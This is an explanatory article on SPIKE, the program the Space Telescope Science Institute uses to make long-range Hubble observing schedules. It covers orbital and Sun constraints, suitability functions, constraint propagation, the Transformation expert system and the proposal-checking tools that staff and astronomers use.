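# SPIKE and the human review of Hubble Space Telescope observing schedules

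## Why Hubble needs a long-range schedule and who makes it

SPIKE is the program that the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore uses to plan Hubble Space Telescope observations months in advance. STScI runs Hubble's science operations under a contract with NASA, whose Goddard Space Flight Center in Greenbelt, Maryland, controls the spacecraft. Programmers at STScI began work on SPIKE in 1987, and planners there have used it since shortly after Hubble's launch in April 1990. The program calculates when each observation is possible and assigns it to a part of the year. Staff inspect the result, make any changes they think necessary, and pass it on one week at a time to colleagues who build the detailed timetable with a separate program, the Science Planning and Scheduling System (SPSS). Most published accounts of SPIKE come from people who built or ran it.

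To Hubble's planners, an exposure is one data-taking operation by one instrument on one target. A visit is a group of exposures that the telescope carries out together. STScI schedules visits, which papers from the 1990s call "scheduling units".

### What the orbit allows

Hubble orbits the Earth about every 95 minutes, low enough for the Space Shuttle to have reached it. At that height the planet fills much of the sky and can hide a target for up to 40 minutes of each orbit, according to Miller's *Planning and Scheduling the Hubble Space Telescope*. Gainor (2020) explains in *Not Yet Imagined*, a NASA history of the telescope's operations, that some targets near the poles of the orbit stay in view throughout. But the Sun makes parts of that region unobservable for some of the year, according to the *HST Primer*, STScI's current guide for applicants.

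Hubble must not point close to the Sun, the Moon or the bright edge of the Earth. The Sun matters most for planning months ahead because its position among the stars depends on the date. STScI's *2.6 Scheduling Efficiency and Visit Orbit Limits* gives the present limit as about 60 degrees from the Sun. Since the Sun moves about one degree a day against the stars, a target on its path is out of reach for about four months a year.

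Hubble can turn only a limited amount about its line of sight, an angle engineers call roll, because its solar panels need sunlight and its temperatures must stay in balance. The permitted roll angles for a given target change through the year, so an astronomer who asks for a particular orientation, say to lay the slit of a spectrograph along a galaxy, in effect limits the observation to a particular season.

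Hubble tracks guide stars with its fine guidance sensors to hold still during an exposure. The sensors see only small patches of sky. Gainor reports that they needed about 100 catalogued stars per square degree, but the best existing catalogue averaged six. STScI staff therefore scanned 1,477 photographic plates covering the whole sky and spent eight years on a new catalogue of nearly 19 million objects. STScI's *Cycle34 TAC Talk HST Status*, a 2026 briefing for the committee that reviews requests for observing time, says the telescope ideally uses two guide stars, on two of its three sensors. Whether a target has a suitable pair can depend on the telescope's roll angle.

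Hubble also loses observing time to the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region of high radiation that it crosses several times a day and in which it does not normally observe. In the first months after launch, particles there altered the memory of the fine guidance sensors, and controllers had to work out special procedures for the crossings. Because of the anomaly, no uninterrupted observation can run longer than five or six orbits.

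Hubble completes about 106 orbits a week. STScI now schedules about 81 of them, slightly fewer than the 82 to 84 it scheduled before Hubble began working with a single gyroscope, a device that senses the telescope's rotation. Working with one gyroscope also cut the share of the sky that Hubble can reach at any moment from about 80 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

### Planning a year ahead

Johnston explains in *Spike*, a progress report from late 1991, that the design of Hubble and its ground system forces staff to schedule nearly every activity in detail beforehand. The schedule specifies the commands that the onboard computers will execute and when the ground can send commands and receive data. Astronomers at a mountain observatory can change the night's plan to suit the weather, but Hubble's observers can intervene in real time only to make small pointing corrections that bring a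 target into an instrument's aperture. Any checks on a schedule must therefore be done before it is sent to the telescope.

From the start, Hubble had a large number of observations to schedule, which Johnston put at 10,000 to 30,000 a year. Miller and Johnston, who both worked on SPIKE, wrote in 1991 that a year's pool held about 300 proposals, with tens of thousands of exposures on a few thousand targets, and that a visit averaged about five exposures. At that average, Johnston's range works out to roughly 2,000 to 6,000 visits a year, or 40 to 115 a week.

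The whole year has to be planned at once because of the links between observations, not just their number. Astronomers can ask for exposures in a certain order, at set intervals, or only if an earlier exposure finds something, and these links can span months. For example, if one visit must follow another by at least 90 days, a planner who considers only the coming week might put the first in a convenient gap in March and see nothing wrong with the schedule. But if the Sun then blocks the target from June to September, the second visit has to wait until October. If the astronomer has also set a maximum interval, it may be impossible to complete the pair.

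No one can usefully plan the whole year to the minute. Miller notes that many constraints are impossible to predict in detail so far ahead, and that planners know the exact observing time available to a visit only a few months in advance. STScI therefore splits the planning by time scale. Planners use SPIKE to make the long-range plan, which covers a year or more. This plan at first assigned each visit to a single week, but since the mid-1990s it has given visits a range of dates called a plan window. Other staff use SPSS to make the weekly calendar, which sets the order and timing, to the minute, of everything within one week.

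### SPSS and the origin of SPIKE

The original design had no such split. In 1981, when STScI was just starting up, NASA gave the company TRW a contract for the Science Operations Ground System (SOGS), the software for running Hubble's science program. Its central scheduler was SPSS. Muscettola and Smith write in *Decomposability and Scalability in Space-Based Observatory Scheduling* that SPSS, a Fortran program, was meant to take in a year of astronomers' programs and produce executable instructions for the spacecraft. They attribute its "somewhat checkered history" partly to the difficulty of the problem and partly to conventional programming methods. Muscettola and Smith were developing their own scheduler at Carnegie Mellon University, so they had reason to emphasize the existing one's faults, but earlier press reports were harsher.

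In March 1989, a year before launch, M. Mitchell Waldrop wrote about SOGS in *Science* under the headline "Will the Hubble Space Telescope Compute?", and the RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum on computer failures, published long extracts. Waldrop argued that the basic problem was conceptual. NASA had specified an algorithm that scheduled the telescope minute by minute, on the unspoken assumption that the system could build up a month or a year by adding thousands of these short schedules together. But the number of possible combinations grows faster than exponentially. Ten observations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about 2.4 billion billion. Computer scientists had known of this "combinatoric explosion" for some 40 years. Their usual remedy was to give the program something like a road map so that it did not try every route, but SOGS had no such guide.

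SOGS also had more ordinary engineering faults. TRW's team, which peaked at 150 people, worked from a two-inch-thick requirements document written by a NASA-appointed committee. Fixing one part of the code almost always caused new faults elsewhere. Ethan Schreier, STScI's associate director for operations, complained to Waldrop that installing a new release brought the whole system down for days. By 1989 SOGS had grown to about a million lines of code, roughly ten times the estimate, and its cost had risen from $30 million to about $70 million. It ran at a third of its optimum speed.

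The figures in the RISKS Digest extracts cover all of SOGS, so they do not show how much of the expense or slowness was due to SPSS. STScI was also an interested party, having complained about the system from the start. But James Weiss, who managed the telescope's data systems at NASA headquarters, did not defend the way NASA had bought the software. He told Waldrop that SOGS was "probably the last example of the old system".

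Hubble was due to launch in October 1986, but the loss of the shuttle Challenger that January delayed the launch until 1990. In a 1987 report quoted by Gainor, STScI conceded that operations on the original date would have begun "with a great many restrictions". The delay gave an STScI team led by the astronomer Rodger Doxsey time to work with NASA and the contractors to make SOGS usable.

SPSS lacked a long-range view of the schedule, so others set out to provide one. In *Expert systems tools for Hubble Space Telescope observation scheduling*, Miller, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987) described a plan for expert systems that would work alongside the existing ground system. Expert systems are programs that apply the kind of rules a human specialist uses. These would analyse the whole pool of observations over a long period, find the best times for each and display plans graphically. A first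 prototype scheduler ran on a workstation built for the programming language Lisp and used a commercial expert-system kit. For SPIKE itself, the developers kept little from such kits beyond a windowing package and wrote the rest in about 40,000 lines of Lisp. At launch, STScI had eight workstations for running, developing and testing SPIKE.

SPSS continued to produce Hubble's weekly schedules. SPIKE's developers adapted it to schedule single weeks for other satellites, but Johnston ruled this out for Hubble because of the "extreme cost" of connecting SPIKE to the software that generates the telescope's commands. The work was therefore divided between the two programs because of expense as well as the size of the problem.

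SPIKE's first years in service did not go as its developers had expected. Hubble's main mirror turned out to have the wrong shape, astronomers had to revise observing plans they had made years earlier, and too few programs were ready to schedule. By late 1991 planners had used SPIKE to generate a true long-term schedule only once. They routinely used it to select observations for about two months ahead.

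### From request to telescope

An observation begins as a proposal. A review committee judges it against others, and the director of STScI awards the telescope time. A successful astronomer then submits a Phase II program, which gives detailed instructions on targets, instruments, exposures and timing. Software translates these into visits; in the early years, an expert system called Transformation did this. SPIKE works out when each visit can take place and produces a suitability function, which gives a number for every possible start time. A planner uses it to commit the visit to a week or, now, to set its plan window. The visits available for a given week go to SPSS, which staff use to build the weekly calendar. From the calendar they generate the command load, the stored instructions that the telescope will execute. Goddard checks the load and sends it up through a relay satellite, and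 Hubble makes the observation and records the data. Miller and Johnston describe how SPSS returned to SPIKE a list of the visits scheduled for the week, with their start times and roll angles, and how the data-processing system later supplied the definitive list of what the telescope had done. SPIKE compared the two lists and showed the planner any differences.

The astronomer who wrote the program sets its requirements but does not choose its dates. In its 2026 briefing, STScI asked the reviewers to check that every special requirement was necessary for the science, and added in brackets, "But leave the scheduling to us!" STScI's *How Is HST Scheduled?* describes the current duties of the groups that do this work. A program coordinator checks the Phase II program into the database and prepares its visits for scheduling. Long-range planners assign the windows and try to keep to them, but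 move them when circumstances change. Calendar builders, in the Short Term Scheduling group, assemble each week's calendar.

Building calendars took a good deal of human labour in the early 1990s. Muscettola and Smith describe "a sizable group of operations astronomers" who interactively placed observations on the SPSS time line. SPSS was meant to produce a year of instructions, but it had become a tool people used to work out one week. Founders and funders had not foreseen how many people the telescope would need. A 1976 report that proposed the institute expected a staff of 89 at launch. By 1990 the institute employed 390, though many of them had nothing to do with scheduling.

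At Goddard, the Flight Operations Team issues every command Hubble receives. The team and its supporting engineers also monitor the telescope's telemetry and deal with faults. Gainor recounts that in the early days, control-center staff also merged the science and engineering schedules and translated the result into detailed instructions, a job that later moved to STScI. Controllers worked in shifts around the clock at that time. In June 2011, Goddard switched to an automated ground system, cut the number of controllers from 21 to seven, and began to staff the control room regularly only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., five days a week. Outside those hours, Hubble now carries out its stored schedule with no controller regularly on duty, and the ground system alerts staff by smartphone if something goes wrong.

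## How SPIKE represents constraints and preferences

Each visit that SPIKE schedules has conditions. Some come from the telescope, such as keeping clear of the Sun, and some from the astronomer, such as a particular date or orientation. Breaking some conditions might damage the telescope, while breaking others would only make the data slightly worse. SPIKE's developers chose the suitability function to express all of them in the same form, so that the program could combine them and planners could see the trade-offs.

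### One scale for rules and preferences

A suitability function gives a number, S(t), for each possible start time t of an activity, which may be a single exposure or a whole visit. The activity must not start when S(t) is 0, but any positive value permits it. A value of 1 is nominal, and values between 0 and 1 mark less desirable times. *Knowledge Based Tools for Space Telescope Planning and Scheduling*, by Miller, Johnston and colleagues (1988), also allowed values above 1 for especially good times, but Miller and Johnston mentioned only values up to 1 when they defined the function in 1991.

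Miller and Johnston illustrate the scale with two rules. The first is that Hubble must never point within 40 degrees of the Sun. (The present limit is stricter, at 62.5 degrees according to STScI.) For any target, SPIKE can calculate the dates on which the Sun is too close. The suitability is 0 on those dates and 1 on the rest.

The second rule concerns roll. The nominal roll on any date is the one that gives the solar panels the best view of the Sun. Miller and Johnston write that a deviation of up to 30 degrees is sometimes allowable but "should be avoided unless necessary". If an astronomer wants a fixed orientation on the sky, the suitability would be 1 on dates when that orientation matches the nominal roll. It might be 0.5 when the telescope would have to turn 20 degrees away from nominal, and it would be 0 beyond 30 degrees.

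The 0.5 is only an illustration, but somebody has to choose such a number in the real system. Geometry determines when the Sun is 40 degrees from a target, but not how much worse a 20-degree roll is than none. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that setting the shapes and scales of the functions takes human judgement. They also describe a preference for times when three independent pairs of guide stars are available, although one pair is acceptable. The value of the two spare pairs is also a matter of opinion. In 1988 the developers still listed the relative importance of different constraints among the questions that needed substantial investigation.

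A suitability of 0.6 may reflect a judgement that someone made long before the visit existed. SPIKE applies that judgement to every visit in the same way, so a planner who disagrees with it in a particular case has to say so separately.

SPIKE stores each function as a series of steps, with a constant value over each interval of time. Multiplying two such functions produces another step function. SPIKE can therefore combine any number of constraints in the same form, and programmers can add a new type of constraint without rewriting the old ones.

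### Dividing the plan into weeks

SPIKE divides the period it plans into segments. For Hubble, these are normally weeks, in a plan that covers several years. The developers' first idea was to start with segments of about two months and then divide them. Hubble's orbit slowly swings around the Earth's axis, and the viewing conditions that depend on this motion repeat about every two months. Segments can be any length above about a day and need not be equal.

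A visit committed to a week must start in that week, so SPIKE sets its suitability to 0 at all other times. The commitment does not fix the day or the order of the visits, and a visit that starts late in the week may end in the next one. SPIKE also keeps more detail about a visit than its week number. For example, if the Sun rules out the first three days of the week, the visit's suitability remains 0 for those days.

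### Combining constraints

An absolute constraint applies to a single observation, regardless of how others are scheduled. Examples are the limits on pointing near the Sun and Moon, the supply of guide stars, any dates the astronomer has specified, and a requirement to observe a variable star at a certain phase of its cycle. SPIKE can work out the effect of these constraints before planning starts, and that effect does not change as the plan fills up.

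A relative constraint ties the time of one observation to that of another, as the 90-day interval does in the earlier example. Committing any visit to a time can therefore change the suitability of other visits.

SPIKE combines the constraints on an activity by multiplying them:

S(t) = s₁(t) × s₂(t) × … × sₙ(t)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the suitability functions of the separate constraints. Because they are multiplied, a time that any constraint gives 0 is ruled out, however suitable it is in other respects. Mild preferences against a time also compound, so three constraints that each give it 0.8 reduce its overall suitability to about 0.51.

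A visit usually contains several exposures, each with its own function. Miller and colleagues combine these functions by taking their geometric mean, which for n exposures is the nth root of the product of their values. A plain product would give a visit a low score merely for having many exposures. The mean avoids this, but if any exposure has a value of 0 at a given time, the whole visit still cannot be scheduled then. SPIKE keeps exposures separate when a planner examines a single observing program. To plan the whole pool, it discards the exposures and treats each visit as one activity, which cuts the number of items to about a fifth.

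The table shows how constraints and preferences combine for two visits over six weeks. The numbers are invented, and each applies to a whole week. Visit A has a Sun constraint and a preference for weeks with little stray light. Visit B has absolute constraints, already combined, and must start two to three weeks after A.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
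| A: Sun constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A: stray-light preference | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A: product of the two | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: its own constraints | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| A, allowing for the link to B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, allowing for the link to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| B, with A committed to week 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Stray light is best for A in weeks 4 and 5, but the Sun constraint is 0 in those weeks, so the product is 0. Week 6 has a product of 0.5 and looks possible.

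SPIKE then applies the link between the visits, a step its developers call propagation. It calculates which times for B are compatible with the times open to A, and multiplies B's own suitability by the result. B cannot start in week 1 or 2, because A would have had to start before the plan began. SPIKE then works in the other direction. If A started in week 6, B would have to start in week 8 or 9, after the plan ends, so A's suitability in week 6 falls from 0.5 to 0. SPIKE repeats the two steps until neither function changes. In this case, repeating them removes no more times.

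A real plan runs for years, so its end would seldom rule out a week in this way. But week 6 would also be impossible for A if the plan continued and the Sun blocked B's target in weeks 8 and 9.

Now suppose a planner commits A to week 2, its best week. SPIKE sets A's suitability to 0 in every other week and propagates the change. B can then start only in week 4 (suitability 0.6) or week 5 (suitability 1). Week 6, previously open to B, is now closed.

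The link in this example is strict, and every interval from two to three weeks is equally good. SPIKE can also handle preferences. Johnston and Adorf (1992), in *Scheduling with neural networks*, describe continuous suitability functions as a way to represent "soft" relationships in time. For example, an astronomer might want a second observation exactly 14 days after the first but accept 20. The suitability function for the second observation would then fall gradually on either side of the preferred date.

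### Constraints that follow from other constraints

Some links between observations follow from others that the astronomer has specified. If observation B must start 10 to 20 days after observation A, and C must start 30 to 40 days after B, then C must start 40 to 60 days after A. SPIKE derives this third constraint and stores it with the other two.

If the astronomer has also asked for C no more than 45 days after A, the derived constraint narrows to between 40 and 45 days. This tightens the original links. Since C must come at least 30 days after B, B can now be at most 15 days after A. Similarly, C can be at most 35 days after B. If the astronomer had instead asked for C within 35 days of A, no schedule could satisfy all three requirements.

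Johnston explains that Transformation, the expert system that groups exposures into visits, uses SPIKE's routines to make the time constraints "path-consistent", meaning that the direct constraint between any two observations is at least as tight as any constraint implied through a third. Transformation saves the results in files along with the visits, so SPIKE does not have to recalculate them for each trial schedule. This matters because every trial commitment may affect many visits. According to Miller and Johnston, the gain in performance was well worth the extra calculation and memory.

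Most visits in the observing pool have no link to most others, which also limits the amount of calculation. SPIKE groups activities that affect one another, directly or through intermediate links, into what its developers call a dependency cluster. A change to one visit can propagate only within its cluster, so SPIKE can ignore the rest of the pool.

### How much a week can hold

Unlinked visits may still compete for the same week. SPIKE handles this with resource constraints, which limit what all the visits in a week may use in total. The resources include exposure time, data volume, contacts with the relay satellites and time for real-time interaction with the telescope. A nearly full week may have room for a short visit but not a long one.

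*An Approach To Rescheduling Activities Based On Determination of Priority and Disruptivity* (Sponsler and Johnston, 1990) describes how SPIKE also represents each resource as a suitability function. The function's value for a given week falls as visits use up the resource that week. This puts resource shortages on the same scale as constraints from the Sun or stray light.

Suppose that other visits have already filled week 5 in the example. With A in week 2, B must go in week 4, where its suitability is 0.6. If the planner moved A to week 3, A's suitability would drop from 1 to 0.8, but B could go in week 6, where its suitability is 1. A's best week may therefore no longer be the best choice for the pair. With thousands of visits, there are far too many combinations to compare one by one, so SPIKE uses search algorithms to find a good one.

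The weekly limits also reflect policy. STScI deliberately oversubscribed each week, planning more than the telescope could do so that the schedule would stay full when some visits dropped out. High-priority programs, all of which STScI expected to carry out unless technical problems prevented it, took up about 70 percent of the estimated observing time. A larger pool of "supplemental" programs supplied the rest, and each had only a moderate chance of being observed. Sponsler and Johnston write that planners adjusted SPIKE's limits on exposure time and data volume to allow 30 percent oversubscription. A year later, Miller and Johnston gave the target as about 20 percent. SPIKE could therefore show space in a week when its visits already needed more time than the week contained.

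### What the long-range model leaves out

Johnston describes SPIKE's long-term suitability functions as abstract and relatively coarse in time, which the developers intended. SPSS, the system they were supplementing, always worked from detailed orbital events, even uncertain ones. Miller and colleagues say that long plans therefore required a great deal of computation. SPIKE reduces the computation by leaving out detail, which someone has to restore before the telescope can act on the plan.

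A plan that assigns visits only to weeks loses some of the detail in their timing constraints. If visit B must follow visit A by two to three weeks, a plan with A in week 2 and B in week 4 appears to meet the constraint. But if A starts on the Friday of week 2 and B on the Monday of week 4, they are only ten days apart, so whoever builds the calendar has to check the actual dates. *Achieving Stable Observing Schedules in an Unstable World* (Giuliano 1998) describes a later version of SPIKE that adjusts the dates open to the second visit once the telescope has carried out the first.

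A weekly plan also omits whatever depends on the order of the visits. Hubble turns at about 6 degrees a minute, so a move of 90 degrees takes about 15 minutes. It then needs another 13 minutes to correct its pointing and find its guide stars. Nobody can calculate how long a turn will take until the targets are in order. *Recommendations for optimizing rapid ultraviolet HST observations of gravitational wave optical counterparts* (Strolger, Rest and colleagues, 2020) describes how the turns and guide-star acquisitions are added in the weekly calendar. Staff then request contacts with the relay satellites, and may have to change the calendar again as a result.

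The time a visit will need is calculated months ahead and includes overheads, such as setting up an instrument, as well as the exposures. Miller and colleagues call SPIKE's figures for resource use estimates. Miller and Johnston describe the overhead times that Transformation and SPIKE calculate as "accurate", but they were comparing them with the software astronomers used to prepare their programs, which checked little more than whether an entry was in the right form. The figures were good enough to expose faults in astronomers' programs, but they could go out of date. Giuliano notes that some parts of the telescope wore out and others performed better than expected, for instance by needing less time for acquisitions. A duration calculated under the old conditions might then be wrong.

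Hubble's position is the hardest thing to predict. Its orbit is low enough for the thin upper atmosphere to slow it down, and the density of the air there varies with the Sun's activity. In 1988 Miller and colleagues thought they could accurately predict the telescope's position along its orbit about three months ahead. According to STScI's current guide, however, a prediction made two days ahead can be wrong by as much as 30 kilometres, and one made 44 days ahead by about 4,000 kilometres, which Hubble covers in about nine minutes. A prediction that far off can be wrong about whether the Earth will block Hubble's view of a brief event.

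The orbit's orientation in space is easier to forecast, and Miller and colleagues put the limit at about a year ahead. This allows SPIKE to work with averages. Nobody can predict many months ahead when Hubble will enter the South Atlantic Anomaly on a given day, but the share of that day when a target is visible and the telescope is outside the anomaly depends only on the orbit's orientation. SPIKE can therefore estimate how many opportunities there will be that day and how long they will last, without knowing when they will occur. It treats scattered light in a similar way.

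An average is enough to compare weeks, but it is less useful for an observation that needs a particular minute. Giuliano says that planners cannot schedule highly constrained observations accurately until they know the precise orbit. Astronomers can help by allowing some flexibility. In 1994 Miller reported that STScI was developing a new submission system that would let astronomers specify how to lengthen or shorten their exposures to fit the time available.

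Because of these gaps, a visit with a positive suitability may still be impossible. Sponsler and Johnston point out that SPIKE guarantees only that a visit can go somewhere in the week. The SPSS operators, who built the weekly calendar, then had to find the place. They could fail because the week was oversubscribed, or because solar activity had changed the orbit since SPIKE made its calculations. Visits that were each possible on their own could also conflict, and the automatic scheduler in SPSS could make this worse by choosing times that left no space for the rest. When SPSS could not place a visit, it returned the visit with a rudimentary explanation, such as the name of the violated constraint. SPIKE's plan for that week was then wrong, and the returned visits had to go back into the pool.

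Even this check missed some errors because they were in the data that both programs used. A guide star that appears single in the catalogue may be two stars close together, which Hubble cannot track. SPIKE and anyone building the calendar would count the star as available. Miller and colleagues anticipated that planners might discover the fault only when the observation failed. Planners would then have to reschedule it and look for other visits that depended on the same star.

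## Checking each observing program before it is scheduled

Planners use SPIKE first to examine each observing program by itself, then to fit its visits into a plan with those of other programs. Miller, writing after four years of operations, lists these as SPIKE's two uses. In the first stage, planners look for faults within the program, such as two requests that cannot both be met on any one date.

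### What planners saw on the screen

Miller and Johnston reproduce a typical SPIKE screen from 1991, which had three windows. The first covered six months and showed several exposures, each in its own row with a graph of its combined suitability over time. The second, below it, enlarged one exposure and plotted the separate constraints behind the combined graph. The third, on the right, held text about the schedule, exposures and constraints.

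The enlarged exposure in the example was of a star less than one degree from the Sun's yearly path across the sky, so both the Sun and the Moon pass close to it. SPIKE listed separate constraints for the Sun, the Moon, orbital viewing time, and zodiacal light, which is sunlight scattered by dust in the solar system. Planners could click on a visit to see its exposures, click on the time scale to zoom in or out, and open new windows. SPIKE also produced printed plots and plain-text reports.

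Planners needed the separate graphs because they could not tell from a combined suitability of 0 what had caused it. Suppose an astronomer asks for an orientation that Hubble can reach only in December and January, and for a date in June, when another telescope will observe the same star. Hubble could meet either request alone, but the product of their suitabilities is 0 all year. A planner would see only a flat line on the combined graph, but could see from the separate graphs that one constraint can be met in winter and the other in June.

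SPIKE also had an explanation facility, which Miller says could help users understand why an observation was impossible to schedule, so that they could modify its constraints. But which constraint to modify depended on what the astronomer hoped to learn from the observation.

### How Transformation built the visits

SPIKE took its visits from an expert system called Transformation. The astronomer's list of exposures left out much of the information the ground system needed, such as the most efficient order, how to group the exposures and which extra operations would support them. Gerb, one of the developers, explains in *Transformation Reborn* (1991) how the software supplied this information.

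Transformation first ordered the exposures to satisfy the astronomer's timing constraints. It then went down the list and grouped each exposure with the one before if this improved efficiency and there was no reason to keep the two apart. The smallest groups, called alignments, held exposures that shared a pointing, an orientation and a data rate. Transformation combined alignments that could use the same pair of guide stars, and then put these larger groups into one visit if they had to follow each other immediately.

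Transformation next added operations that the astronomer had not listed. For example, if someone on the ground had to analyse an image before the next exposure could begin, it inserted time for the analysis. If an exposure was too long for the period when the target was in view, Transformation replaced it with two of about half the length and recalculated the overheads. If these were still too long, it tried three. The exposure could not always be divided evenly, because many of Hubble's instruments accept only exposure times that are multiples of a fixed unit.

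Transformation then calculated how long each exposure and visit would take. For each exposure, it allowed time for steps such as opening the shutter, moving a filter into place and reading out the data. For each visit, it also worked out how many times the Earth would hide the target, and added time to find the guide stars again after each interruption.

Finally, it listed problems, including observations that would be difficult or impossible to schedule, observations that would cause trouble when staff generated the telescope's commands, and exposures that violated Hubble's limits. One of Gerb's examples is an alignment that was too long for an orbit but that Transformation could not split.

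Staff could overrule Transformation. It saved its ordering and grouping decisions in a text file, which an expert could edit and load for a second run. That run used the edited decisions as if the software had produced them. An expert could also edit the file that entered the results in the scheduling database. Transformation produced reports on its more complicated decisions, so staff could see how it had grouped the exposures before they changed anything.

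The original version, built in 1985, was much harder to follow. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal call it one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation in *Maintaining an expert system for the Hubble Space Telescope ground support* (1987). It grew to almost 1,000 rules and more than 100,000 lines. No one could predict which rule would act next without understanding the whole collection, so when a result was wrong, developers struggled to find the rule responsible. In the autumn of 1988 they began rewriting the system in Lisp, with rules that ran in a fixed order. Gerb says the rewrite made it practical to add more warnings about faulty programs. People other than the developers could now sometimes read the rules and work out what they did.

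### Faults in the first observing programs

Astronomers submitted their early programs through the Remote Proposal Submission System, which STScI had used since 1986. Its validation software caught syntax errors, typing mistakes, improper values and missing information. An observing program could pass all these checks and still be impossible to carry out. According to Miller and Johnston, Transformation and SPIKE were the first systems in the chain that could detect planning and scheduling problems.

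STScI's planners first used SPIKE for real observations in "Cycle 0", a mixed period of tests and early science that was due to end in the summer of 1991. (A cycle is one round of proposals and observations, normally about a year.) NASA had already set the timeline for tests of the instruments' scientific performance, and the planners used SPIKE to verify it. They also used SPIKE to schedule programs by astronomers with guaranteed observing time, placing them in weeks that had room.

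This work exposed what Miller and Johnston call "a number of scheduling problems" in the programs. Often an astronomer had inadvertently specified inconsistent requirements. This is an easy mistake, because each requirement may be reasonable on its own.

Other problems emerged only when the software calculated accurate instrument overheads and orbital viewing times. Suppose a target is in view for 55 minutes of each orbit and the astronomer asks for a 50-minute exposure. If Hubble needs 10 minutes to find its guide stars and prepare the instrument, the exposure is 5 minutes too long. Transformation might solve the problem by splitting the exposure. If the science required an unbroken exposure, the astronomer would have to change something else.

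In these cases the software detected the problem, and STScI staff used SPIKE's displays to find its cause. Miller says the remedy was to modify the program, for example by relaxing a constraint or choosing a different way to carry out the observation. Miller and Johnston write that staff would "assist the proposer" in making changes, which suggests that the astronomer had a say in any that affected the science. Neither paper specifies who made the final decision.

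### Moving the checks to the astronomer

When staff found a fault in a program after submission, scheduling was delayed while the astronomer changed the program. By 1991 Miller and Johnston were investigating how to add scheduling checks to the submission software, so that astronomers would learn of some problems immediately. Gerb mentions plans for a version of Transformation that astronomers could run at their own institutions.

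The result was Remote Proposal Submission 2 (RPS2), which STScI introduced in 1995, according to Douglas's *RPS2 Proposal Submission Software*. Miller had described the aim as giving astronomers "essentially the same tools" as STScI staff, including Transformation and SPIKE. *Observing with HST III* announced that observers would also define their observations as visits from Cycle 5 onward. Transformation had previously grouped the exposures by rules that astronomers could not see, and they often needed several exchanges with STScI to get the grouping they wanted.

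Peterson and Younger (1999), in *Remote Proposal Submission 2 User's Manual*, describe how RPS2 checked a program in three steps:

1. The syntax check looked for errors in the form of the entries.
2. The feasibility check used Transformation to calculate how long each exposure would take and how the exposures would fill the orbits.
3. The schedulability check used a part of SPIKE called the Constraint Analysis Spike Module to calculate when Hubble could meet each constraint during the coming cycle.

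Each step depended on the ones before it, so the manual told astronomers to correct syntax errors before dealing with the other messages. A program with one visit to one target took about 10 minutes to process the first time, and some large programs took more than half an hour.

The astronomer saw a simpler version of the planners' display. RPS2 drew a bar graph for each constraint, and below them a final bar showing the dates when all the constraints allowed the visit. It plotted every constraint the astronomer had imposed, but only those physical constraints that affected the possible dates. For instance, a bar for the Sun appeared only if the Sun came within 50 degrees of the target, the limit at the time. Clicking on a constraint listed the dates it allowed, and clicking on an error message gave a longer explanation.

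Peterson and Younger warn that RPS2 might still show a visit as possible on a date when it was not, or the reverse, because it lacked some of the software at STScI. In particular, it could not check for guide stars, so an astronomer could submit a program with no errors and learn only later that the target had no suitable pair.

The timeline for each orbit was also only a model. RPS2 might show two exposures next to each other in one orbit, but Hubble might have to take them separately because of the South Atlantic Anomaly. The manual told astronomers to require an uninterrupted sequence if they needed one. But it also warned that such requirements could add overhead and make a visit harder to schedule, and said they should have a scientific justification. A detailed timeline might tempt astronomers to demand more precision than their science required.

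RPS2 let astronomers submit a program with errors, but it displayed a red warning. If an astronomer could not remove an error, they were supposed to discuss it with the program coordinator, and STScI would not accept the program for processing until they had talked. This allowed for errors that were impossible to remove because of a bug or limitation in RPS2. In those cases, the coordinator told the astronomer how to proceed.

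As the tools improved, STScI expected more of astronomers. Its Cycle 10 instructions, *2.1 How to Submit Phase II Information*, say that observers "now have the capability and responsibility" to submit programs that are feasible and schedulable as well as correct in form. The coordinator could help them do this.

STScI later replaced RPS2 with the Astronomer's Proposal Tool (APT). According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, advances in computer software and hardware had made RPS2 obsolete. Astronomers still use APT for both Phase I, the initial request for telescope time, and the detailed Phase II program.

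### Asking for fewer constraints

With one tool for both phases, STScI could consider some scheduling questions before it awarded any time. This became important when the review committee began to approve more large programs. In Cycles 11 and 12, more than a third of observing time went to programs of over 100 orbits each. Several of those accepted for Cycle 12 competed for the same dates because their targets were the same or neighbouring. Planners had to arrange compromises between them on a larger scale than ever before. From Cycle 13, STScI asked applicants for large programs to supply some Phase II information in Phase I, so that both they and the planners could judge whether the constraints were feasible.

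STScI still has different rules for large programs. In Cycle 34, according to STScI's *HST Proposal Categories*, anyone requesting 75 orbits or more must plan with the shortest viewing time the target has during Hubble's 56-day orbital cycle. STScI enforces the same minimum in Phase II. The visits will then fit whenever planners schedule them, though the astronomer gives up some observing time in orbits with longer viewing times. Applicants must also describe their program's scheduling in the proposal.

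Most proposals get no technical review in Phase I. STScI's *HST Proposal Implementation and Execution* explains that STScI reviews feasibility in Phase II, after it has awarded the time. Some accepted programs therefore prove impossible, for example because there are no suitable guide stars or because no date satisfies the constraints.

STScI tries to prevent some of these failures by limiting constraints in advance. STScI's *HST Observation Types* requires applicants to list and briefly justify every special requirement in Phase I, and they may not use any that STScI has not approved at that stage. Reid (2025), in *Planning and Scheduling Observations with Hubble and Webb*, allows a narrow exception for constraints the astronomer could not have foreseen. Reid also asks the lead astronomer on each program to check that the constraints "really are necessary" for the science, since tightly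 constrained programs are more likely to be delayed by a year or more.

An astronomer may lose observing time if requirements are found to conflict after the proposal is accepted. For example, an astronomer can ask to observe a target near the poles of Hubble's orbit while the target is continuously in view. If Phase II work shows that this is incompatible with another requirement, such as a fixed orientation, STScI may revoke the time unless the astronomer relaxes that other requirement.

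A program whose constraints leave only one opportunity a year goes ahead at what STScI calls "shared risk". If the observation fails, STScI may refuse to repeat it unless the astronomer loosens the constraints.

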